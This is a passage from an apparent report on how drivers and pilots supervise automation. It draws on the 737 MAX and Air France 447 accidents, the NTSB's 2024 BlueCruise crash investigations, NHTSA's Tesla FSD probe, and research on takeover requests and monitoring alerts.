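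The simulated failure left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and the crew got alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the crash, so the NTSB could compare three crews' responses.

| Flight | Error in the left sensor | Crew's response to the nose-down movements | Outcome |
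| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° | Cut off the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it off again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements with the switches on the control wheel, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Cut off the electric trim, then apparently restored it about half a minute before impact | Crashed |

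None of these crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The alerts added to the crews' workload and made it harder to tell which procedure to follow first. The way the stabiliser moved may also have misled them. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had corrected it.

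The crew that landed had time to experiment. The captain restored the power, saw the problem come back, and so confirmed that the electric trim was responsible. The crew flew the rest of the way using manual trim. The Ethiopian crew also found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level, and they did not survive. Four months earlier, after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration had described the symptoms in a directive and told pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight.

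The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions, so its findings are stronger evidence about Boeing's test than about what the pilots were thinking. Like Boeing's test, most of the driving experiments described so far present each failure in isolation, so they may overestimate how well drivers cope when a real fault has several effects.

### Air France 447

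The crew of Air France flight 447 had to work out what had failed while controlling the aircraft, and the flight recorders captured how each task affected the other. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

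At first, the aircraft was close to level flight and needed only moderate corrections, mainly to keep the wings level. The pilot at the controls instead made large control movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The investigators attributed the size of these movements to startle and emotional shock, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

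The other pilot should have noticed the climb, but BEA found that identifying the failure apparently became a higher priority for him than monitoring the flight path, so he was unaware of the climb at first. Within about ten seconds of the disconnection, both pilots had recognised that something was wrong with the airspeed display, which was enough to call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The other pilot kept reading the messages on the central display, perhaps to refine his diagnosis, but there was no message that the speeds were unreliable.

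He then spent 12 seconds on the flight path and told his colleague to descend. When the climb began to ease, he apparently thought that problem was under control and went back to the fault. He switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data just before the original source became valid again, which prolonged the loss of a correct reading. According to the investigators, the two tasks interfered with each other, and this largely or even totally prevented the crew from identifying the problem. Noise made this worse, with an altitude alert sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of the lasting stall warning.

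The pilots may also have misunderstood which protections were still working. In its normal mode, the A330's flight control system prevents the pilots from stalling the aircraft. When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the system changed to a mode without that protection. The second pilot read out the change, but his colleague may not have understood what it meant, and BEA suggests that he may still have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. A guidance bar on his display had also reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. He may have followed it, believing that it was keeping him at cruising altitude.

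These are the aviation equivalents of a driver who thinks cruise control is still slowing the car. The pilot also took contradictory actions, reducing thrust at one point as if the aircraft were going too fast and applying full thrust at another as if it were stalling.

Early on, the crew could have flown safely without knowing why the speed readings had disappeared. Once the aircraft had stalled, they could recover only by lowering the nose, and to do that they had to recognise the stall. BEA lists their failure to diagnose it among the events that led to the accident, so the crew's problem was not simply that they diagnosed too much. Acting before diagnosing works while there is a safe default action, and in this case that action stopped being available within about a minute.

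Training had not prepared the crew well. In their simulator session on unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, no messages had appeared on the central display. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, with a warning they expected. Their reactions were not unusual. BEA studied earlier cases in which crews lost airspeed readings while cruising, and almost all the crews that heard a stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant.

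### Startle and surprise in trained pilots

Psychologists distinguish startle, a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and threatening, from surprise, a reaction to an event that does not fit a person's expectations. A loud bang can startle someone who was expecting it, and a silent failure can surprise a driver without startling them. Either reaction might slow diagnosis, because startle could divert attention to the threat and surprise could require the person to work out again what is happening.

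Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate these effects. In a moving simulator, 26 professional pilots each flew eight short flights alone in a light twin-engined aircraft. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike and cargo breaking loose with a loud noise. As they flew, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each flight, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, each from 1 to 5.

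Pilots responded to the numbers 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle, a difference of about 0.2 seconds across the whole scale. Surprise had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for startle and for differences among pilots and among events. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too easy to understand. An unexpected engine failure needs little explanation, whereas the Air France crew faced symptoms that seemed unrelated.

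The pilots' performance depended more on what they had to do than on how startled they were. Compared with a normal take-off, they responded 257 milliseconds more slowly during the engine failure, when they also had to counter the aircraft's tendency to roll and turn, and their accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. In the three flights with control problems, the slowing lasted throughout the 28 seconds measured, but it passed quickly after the lightning strike and after the main display went blank. This supports the idea that controlling a vehicle in trouble leaves less capacity for working out what is wrong with it. The 257-millisecond delay is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds by which extra tasks slowed drivers' braking.

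The startle result is a correlation, and pilots may have rated an event as more startling because they had just struggled with it. The pilots also knew that they were in no danger and that something was likely to go wrong. More experienced pilots slowed down less, so a driver with no emergency training might do worse.

Surprise can disrupt trained responses even if it does not slow a simple task. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which 18 pilots faced an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When these events came as a surprise, the pilots took longer to respond and carried out the correct procedures less well. Pilots practise all three, so rehearsing an emergency at an expected moment does not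 guarantee the same performance at an unexpected one. That should lower expectations of what a single training session could do for a driver.

### How far the comparison applies to drivers

Pilots have many advantages over a driver supervising partial automation. They train regularly for failures, carry checklists and can divide the work with a colleague. They also tend to have more time. The Lion Air crew countered repeated nose-down movements for about six minutes, and even the Air France crew had most of a minute before the lasting stall warning began. The driver in the motorway example has about 2.8 seconds before hard braking has to start. Since professional crews can fail to identify a fault in minutes, it would be unreasonable to expect an untrained driver to do it in seconds.

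The difficulty of the task also differs, which makes the comparison less discouraging for drivers. A single faulty sensor on an airliner can set off several alerts in different systems, and the pilots have to work out which one matters, whereas a driver facing a silent failure gets no alerts. Evidence about alarm overload is therefore of little use for understanding silent failures, though it is relevant to cars that respond to a fault with several messages and sounds at once.

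Drivers also have a better default action. Braking in the lane reduces the energy of almost any crash and works whatever has gone wrong with the sensors, though traffic behind can make it unsafe. Pilots have no equivalent because an aircraft has to keep flying, so the Air France and Ethiopian crews could not stop to think. A driver who has avoided the hazard can usually pull over somewhere safe, check which functions are on, and finish the drive without them.

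## What crash investigations show

Neither driver in the two fatal 2024 crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, braked or steered before impact. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-E electric SUVs that hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night. The NTSB recovered enough data to determine where each driver was facing in the last five seconds. The data provide a lot of evidence about attention before a hazard, but much less about what happens when a driver has to judge the hazard and the automation together, because neither driver seems to have started to make that judgment.

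### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. He had set out about half an hour earlier and was following directions to a charging station on his way back to Houston. His car was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane, where the speed limit was 70 mph. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

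The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The table combines the NTSB's timings with distances calculated from the car's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 s | 970 m | Alert, after the driver has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 12 s | 400 m | Clear line of sight begins |
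| 8 s | 270 m | Another alert, again after at least 5 seconds |
| 5.0–3.6 s | 167–120 m | Looks at the central screen |
| 3.6–3.2 s | 120–107 m | Looks at the road |
| 3.2–1.6 s | 107–53 m | Looks at the screen |
| 1.6–1.2 s | 53–40 m | Looks at the road |
| 1.2–0.2 s | 40–7 m | Looks at the screen |
| 0.2–0 s | 7–0 m | Looks at the road |

The driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds before impact. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances add up to one second.) At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, he had to start braking 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time, but he was then in the middle of his longest glance at the screen. If he had recognised the Honda when he looked up 3.6 seconds before impact, and taken 1.5 seconds to brake, he would still have hit it, but at about 26 mph instead of 75.

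The driver monitoring system issued both alerts to get the driver to look ahead, not to warn him about the Honda. When the second alert sounded, he still had 5.6 seconds before he needed to brake hard, so it did not come too late. He looked up, then back at the screen. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the system's five-second timer. He looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, but during the last five, the system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

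He had somewhat less time than the 12-second sight line suggests, because a driver may see a distant vehicle before being able to tell that it has stopped. The NTSB considered looming the main cue that the Honda was stationary, and at 400 metres its image was growing by only about 8% a second. If a driver could recognise a stationary vehicle only from 200 metres, there would be six seconds until impact, including 3.6 seconds before hard braking had to begin. This is still a second longer than the whole time budget in the motorway example.

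Another driver, in a Chevrolet Cruze without cruise control, came up behind the Honda in the same lane at an estimated 65 to 70 mph. She avoided it with a faster-than-usual lane change, then watched in her mirror as the Ford hit it some 5 to 15 seconds later. She did not remember any lights on the Honda, although police video and a stretched bulb filament suggest that some were on. Her escape shows that an attentive driver could avoid the Honda, but it was narrow enough to show that doing so was not easy.

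The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB concluded that he understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limits were. He may not have known about its 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles, but knowing it would have helped only if he had watched the road long enough to use it.

### Philadelphia

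The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman driving a Ford at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the two stopped cars were outside them or getting out, and both died.

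| Time before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 86 s | BlueCruise is in hands-free mode |
| 26 s | Alert, after the driver has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 5 s | Line of sight to the Elantra begins, if no traffic is in the way |
| 5–0 s | The monitoring system classifies the driver as looking through the windscreen |
| 2 s | A camera photographs her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel |
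| 1 s | The forward camera captures the Elantra about 30 metres ahead |
| 0.4 s | The car's sensors register a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead |
| Last 0.2 s | The car requests a collision warning |
| 0 s | Impact at 72.4 mph |

The data do not confirm that the driver heard that warning, and even if she did, she had no time to act on it. Automatic emergency braking could activate only if the confidence level that the sensors had found a real hazard reached 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The confidence level for the stationary vehicle stayed at 0, so the system never activated.

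The monitoring system recorded the driver as attentive with high confidence, but it may have misclassified looks at a phone as looks through the windscreen. It made that error when NTSB investigators put another person in the same position with a phone at the top of the wheel. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash. Investigators could not examine the phone itself, so they concluded only that phone use was likely.

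The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. A blood test also found cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of her condition while driving. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

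Speed cost her more time than the sight line alone suggests. The Elantra was visible from at least 524 feet, or 160 metres.

| | At 71 mph | At 45 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from first sight to impact | 5.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Time needed for hard braking | 2.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Time budget | 2.8 s | 6.5 s |

Keeping to the speed limit would have more than doubled the time available to react, because a slower car takes longer to reach the hazard and needs less room to stop. The NTSB also concluded that the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

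These figures are based on an empty lane, but at least one car was in it. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers. Two seconds before the Ford crashed, its sensors detected a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, just beyond the Elantra and one lane to the right. The recorder kept only those last two seconds, so the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis had left the lane.

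If the Genesis began to swerve one or two seconds before it passed the Elantra, the Ford driver would have had a clear view for roughly 3.3 to 4.3 seconds. Hard braking needed 2.3 seconds, which would have left only one or two seconds to recognise the hazard and respond. The swerve itself was a warning, but a driver at 71 mph would have had to react to it quickly.

### Could the drivers have avoided the crashes?

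The NTSB concluded that both drivers failed to respond "despite having adequate opportunity to identify the hazard" and start to avoid it. It adds in the same report that decades of research show limits on attention and vigilance make people "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks".

These statements can both be true, although they sound contradictory. The finding about opportunity concerns what an attentive driver could have done in the seconds available, while the statement about monitoring concerns how likely a driver is to be attentive at that moment.

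Suppose that drivers supervising automation are attentive 95% of the time. When a hazard appears that the car will not handle, attentive drivers avoid it in 99 cases out of 100, and inattentive drivers never do. In 10,000 such encounters there would be 595 crashes, and in 500 of them the driver was inattentive. An investigator could correctly say of each of those 500 that an attentive driver would almost certainly have avoided it. An engineer could also have predicted, before any of them happened, that about 500 drivers would not be attentive. (The percentages are invented.)

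"Adequate opportunity" is therefore a reasonable explanation of why a particular crash happened, but a poor argument that the design is safe, and the NTSB does not use it that way. It named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and listed the car's shortcomings as contributing factors. In San Antonio, the automation and emergency braking could not detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, Ford had not properly integrated its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise, which allowed the driver to speed through a work zone. In announcing the findings, the NTSB (2026) said that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

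The evidence that the driver had an adequate opportunity to react is strong in San Antonio, where the sight line was long and another driver had just avoided the Honda. It is weaker in Philadelphia. The NTSB judged only that an attentive driver traveling at the posted speed limit would probably have had enough time, and it could not establish how long the Genesis had blocked the view. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk, so that crash is little guide to how well sober people supervise automation, and San Antonio is more informative on both questions.

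In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed a trained operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's 2019 investigation, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact.

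The Uber operator in the Tempe crash was employed to watch over an experimental system that might well make mistakes. Her case is worrying for anyone who hopes that telling owners about their responsibilities will solve the problem. But it involved one operator at one company, and the NTSB also criticised how Uber supervised its operators, so the crash does not show that training or closer oversight would fail.

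### Did the drivers reach the double task?

The San Antonio, Philadelphia and Tempe crashes do not directly test whether people can diagnose a shortcoming while reacting to a hazard. Drivers face both tasks once they have seen the hazard and have to judge whether the car will deal with it. The San Antonio driver's glances were probably too short for that, particularly since he had no reason to expect a stopped vehicle. The Philadelphia driver was probably looking at her phone, and the Tempe operator looked up too late to do much.

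Crash investigations show that the problem can start before diagnosis, when a driver fails to notice the hazard. A display explaining why the automation had not responded to the Honda would have been useless to a driver who had not noticed it.

Other crashes are less clear. In every earlier Level 2 crash the NTSB investigated, the probable causes included inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance. Sometimes there was direct evidence, as in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, where the driver had been playing a game on his phone. In other cases, the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard in time, and the NTSB inferred from this that they had disengaged.

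A weakness of that inference is that a driver who sees a stopped vehicle and waits for the car to brake may leave the same record as one who never sees it, with constant speed and no braking or steering. If one of the Volvo test-track drivers who watched the object and did nothing had crashed on a motorway, an investigator with only speed, pedal and steering data could easily have concluded that the driver was not paying attention.

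Gaze data help only if they are accurate. From the monitoring data alone, the driver in the Philadelphia crash would seem to have watched the road for five seconds and done nothing, much like the drivers on the test track. The photograph of her hands makes phone use a more likely explanation. Without the photograph, an investigator might have classified the crash as a failure to recognise that the automation was not responding.

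### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Crashes in which the automation has trouble detecting the road raise another question, whether the car warns the driver in time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, has been investigating this in Tesla cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires a driver to supervise it, relies entirely on cameras. Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when conditions such as glare or dust have degraded the cameras' view.

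NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, including one in November 2023 that killed a person. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a common pattern in the crashes the agency reviewed, in which the software did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

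Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though an earlier warning might not have prevented them. The update apparently would have made no difference to the other six.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. An upgrade does not mean that the agency has found a defect. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA said it was concerned about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's detection software. It planned to examine whether the software gives drivers enough time to respond, find out which cars have the update, and analyse six more recent incidents that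 may be related.

### What a late alert leaves the driver to do

With a takeover alert, the driver no longer has to work out from the car's behaviour that the automation is failing, but still has to find the hazard, choose a response and carry it out. A late alert may not leave enough time for even those steps.

The table shows a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 mph. The driver is assumed to start braking hard 1.5 seconds after the alert, slowing the car at 7 metres per second squared.

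| Alert before projected impact | Braking time left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s | 2.5 s | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| 3 s | 1.5 s | Hits the vehicle at about 40 mph |
| 2 s | 0.5 s | Hits the vehicle at about 62 mph |
| 1 s | None | Hits the vehicle at 70 mph |

On these assumptions, the alert has to come at least 3.7 seconds before impact for the driver to stop. With less time, braking can still make the crash less severe, but a driver who has just looked up may not know whether the next lane is clear for a swerve.

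The table is optimistic when visibility is poor, because the driver could need more than 1.5 seconds to find the vehicle ahead. But if that vehicle is still moving, the driver has more time, because the closing speed is lower.

Glare and dust can affect a car's cameras on an empty road, so the car could alert the driver to the poor camera visibility and prompt them to take over before a hazard appears. A driver who got that alert 20 seconds before meeting a stopped vehicle would face an ordinary hazard while driving manually. But drivers would also get more alerts on journeys where the cameras' poor view was the only problem, and they might learn to ignore them.

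The BlueCruise crashes show that an early alert is not always enough to prevent a crash either. The San Antonio driver got an alert eight seconds before impact but still crashed because he looked up too briefly to see why he needed to keep looking.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

A crash on 19 June 2026 shows why early reports are unreliable evidence of what failed. A Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The sheriff's office said the driver had reported using an automated driving assistance system at the time, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). That account alone suggested that the automation had failed.

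Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, gave a different account within days. He said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, had reached 73 mph in a residential area, and had kept the pedal pressed after the crash. Tesla and the driver each had an obvious interest in their own account, but on 16 July, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that federal investigators had confirmed the override.

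A driver can switch the automation on, then press the accelerator and take over the car's speed without switching everything off. If the driver later says the system was on, that statement may be accurate even though they had overridden its speed control. Investigators need data from the car to determine whether the system was controlling the speed.

The override does not fully explain the crash. The driver might have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, reacted to something the car did, or had a medical emergency, and each would have different implications for design. An early report that blames the driver warrants as much caution as one that blames the automation.

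Official crash counts can also mislead. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a fatal crash is reportable as a Level 2 crash even if the driver overrode the system 20 seconds earlier. The rule is sensible because it captures crashes in which the automation switched off just before impact, but a crash's inclusion in the count does not mean that the automation was in control or at fault.

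### What crash data leave out

The most serious gap in crash investigations is that they leave out the hazards drivers handled successfully. Suppose that the automation misses 1,000 hazards. Investigators see ten crashes if drivers handle 990 of them, and 100 crashes if drivers handle only 900. The driver failed in every crash in both cases, so studying the crashes more closely cannot reveal whether drivers succeed 99% of the time or 90%.

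Some successful interventions are recorded. Ford's driver monitoring module saves data when a driver brakes suddenly with BlueCruise on, as well as when an airbag deploys or emergency braking activates. But NHTSA's reporting order covers only crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle being towed. A driver who notices a stopped vehicle early and brakes gently may not trigger any recording.

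Even a complete record of interventions would be hard to interpret. A driver who brakes before the automation is due to act has done the right thing, but no one can then tell whether the car would have braked by itself. Counting every intervention as an automation failure would overstate how often the automation fails.

Many crashes are also missing from the reports. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted Ford. Neither car had sent Ford data showing that the company had to report the crash.

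Manufacturers differ widely in how many crashes they learn about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35 and nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Wireless data from the cars alerted Tesla to 83% of its cases. The NTSB thinks differences in the systems are unlikely to explain the gap, because more than half of new cars from a group of major manufacturers that excludes Tesla can steer and control their speed together. A manufacturer that collects less data can therefore appear to have safer cars. NHTSA believes Tesla may also have under-reported crashes in poor visibility because of limits in how it labelled its data.

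When investigators do reach a car, the data may be incomplete. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, the same type of module worked but saved only two seconds of data from before the impact. Neither car recorded whether its speed-limiting feature was on. The NTSB also needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read the monitoring data. US rules do not require any recording of partial automation, and the NTSB has recommended that NHTSA change this.

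Comparing crash rates avoids some of these problems because it includes journeys where nothing went wrong. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, which compared cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not crash less often. The study covered older models from two manufacturers, Nissan and BMW, so it may not apply to newer hands-free systems. It also doesn't explain the result. Partial automation might make no difference to crashes, or it might prevent some by keeping cars in their lanes and cause others by encouraging drivers to look away.

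## Warnings, displays and automatic braking that reduce the double task

Carmakers can take parts of the double task away from the driver. With a takeover request, the driver doesn't have to work out that the automation can't handle the situation. A display of what the car has detected leaves that judgement to the driver but gives them more evidence. Driver monitoring makes it more likely that the driver is looking at the road when a hazard appears, and automatic emergency braking can respond without the driver.

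### Takeover requests

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above, with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the request, or from the start of the critical event if there was none, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, slightly longer than the 2.6 seconds available for braking in the motorway example. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

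The most useful results come from comparisons within a single experiment, where other conditions stay the same.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster |
| The driver's second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A request that the driver can anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
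| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Use of a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |

The figures for sound or vibration and for anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. At 70 mph, a car travels about 18 metres in the 0.58 seconds that a request saves, and about 42 metres in the time that a handheld device adds. McDonald and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from a warning in their simulated Level 2 car, but the combined evidence suggests that warnings help.

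Simple averages across all the studies show the opposite, at 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without. This is probably because studies with requests more often tested Level 3 and often gave drivers something else to do, while studies without requests more often tested Level 2, where drivers are already supposed to be watching.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, which is not necessarily bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they use the time to check their mirrors and settle into position. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, also notes that longer time budgets generally go with slower but better takeovers. *PADA-AD Test* describes a 20-person experiment in which cutting the time budget from 8 seconds to 5.5 made reactions faster and stronger, and made people even more likely to brake as their first response. *A Study on the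 Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* links faster reactions under time pressure to harsher control and poorer takeovers. A carmaker that judged its warnings by takeover time alone could therefore choose the more dangerous design.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Their meta-analysis covers average response times, but crashes come from the slowest responses. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, so they look better than they should. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

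### Touching the controls and understanding the road

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) describes a simulator study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked up about 0.5 seconds after a takeover request, touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. A driver who steers at two seconds has therefore taken over but may not know whether the next lane is empty.

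Lu measured how long it takes to understand a traffic scene. Thirty-four people watched animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, that showed a three-lane road with four or six other cars from the driver's viewpoint. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Longer clips reduced their errors in the number and position of cars up to a length of about 7 to 12 seconds, while their errors in relative speed were still decreasing at 20 seconds.

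That last result may not apply to recognising a stopped vehicle, even though this also requires judging relative speed. The cars in the clips differed from the participant's own speed by at most 6 mph, whereas a stopped vehicle on a motorway differs by 70 mph. Participants also had to remember every car, which a driver does not need to do to brake. The 7 to 12 seconds is a better guide to how long a driver needs to change lanes safely than to how long they need to brake.

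Lu then showed 32 participants clips of 1 to 9 seconds that ended with a stationary car about 20 metres ahead. They had to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake or do nothing. Cars alongside blocked some escape routes. Even after 9 seconds, participants chose correctly only 75% of the time, and accuracy did not improve significantly with longer clips. People who reproduced the scene more accurately were not much better at choosing. The clips were not interactive and most participants were students, some of whom rarely drove, so experienced drivers might choose better. Still, the result suggests that seeing the hazard and remembering the traffic do not ensure a good decision.

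Mok and colleagues ran two simulator experiments, with 27 and 30 drivers, in which the automation switched off without advance warning 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. Few drivers with 2 seconds got past the hazard safely, but most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did, even in the experiment where they had been watching a video. Each experiment averaged only nine or ten drivers per interval, too few to pinpoint the minimum time drivers need between 2 and 5 seconds.

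The automation in these experiments also failed before the hazard appeared, so drivers could start retaking control before they had anything to avoid. Drivers do not get this extra time when only the hazard reveals a design limit.

### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers on real roads often act before the automation hands over control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and red lights, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off.

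The danger often increased briefly after the driver took over. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Taking over did not necessarily make things worse, because a light press on the brake can switch the automation off, but the gap keeps closing until the car has slowed to the other vehicle's speed. A warning therefore needs to leave enough time for the car to slow that much, not just for the driver to touch the pedal.

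Wang and Zhou also modelled how drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to the period when the automation was still driving. Takeovers were more likely when the vehicle ahead was looming more than the model predicted it would with a human driving. This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car lets a gap close further than they would. It is only an association, though, and drivers may also have been reacting to brake lights or to traffic further ahead.

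The recordings came from people using openpilot, driver-assistance software that either controlled the car or recorded the factory system. These drivers are probably more interested in automation than most owners, and perhaps better at supervising it. Still, the recordings show that many drivers recognise without a warning that they need to intervene, which crash records cannot show.

### Asking the driver to look first

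Lu also tested a monitoring request, which asks the driver to watch the road because a takeover might be necessary. The driver can then start looking before having to act.

Drivers in a simulator played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h. In one drive, the car said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each pedestrian crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, it issued a takeover request 5 seconds before it would have hit them. In another drive, drivers got only the takeover request. Lu analysed the driving of 38 participants, 34 of whom had usable eye-tracking data.

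With the monitoring request, drivers were already looking at the road in 61 of 68 cases when the takeover request came, compared with 15 of 67 without it. They put a hand on the wheel about 3 seconds sooner and braked 0.44 seconds sooner, or about 6 metres earlier at that speed. Their shortest time to collision was 0.27 seconds longer, and they reported a lower workload. When no pedestrians appeared, they braked unnecessarily only once in 114 crossings.

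Most of the benefit probably came from drivers having already looked up. Drivers who got only the takeover request took an average of 1.76 seconds to look at the road, more than a third of the 5 seconds available. The monitoring request prompted drivers to look up before there was a hazard, so they didn't lose that time.

This design suits Level 3 better than Level 2, where the driver should be watching all along. But a Level 2 driver who has been looking at a touchscreen could also benefit, because the request depends on the car's location. A map can show an upcoming crossing or roadworks even if the sensors later miss a pedestrian there.

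### Warnings about hazards that the car has missed

A car cannot issue a takeover request for a hazard it has not detected. Something else has to reveal the missed hazard, such as a second sensor, a map, a check on the camera's image quality, or the driver.

An image-quality check, like the one in Tesla's cars, can warn the driver before a hazard appears, if it works in time. It cannot detect a design limit that applies in clear weather, such as Ford's 65 mph rule.

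Early alerts like these are bound to include many false alarms, because poor visibility is much more common than a hazard that the car will miss. Suppose that the car would miss a hazard in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and that the software gives an alert in 90% of those minutes and in 5% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 90 useful alerts and 4,995 unnecessary ones, or about 55 unnecessary alerts for each useful one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% still leaves 11 for each useful one. (The rates are invented.)

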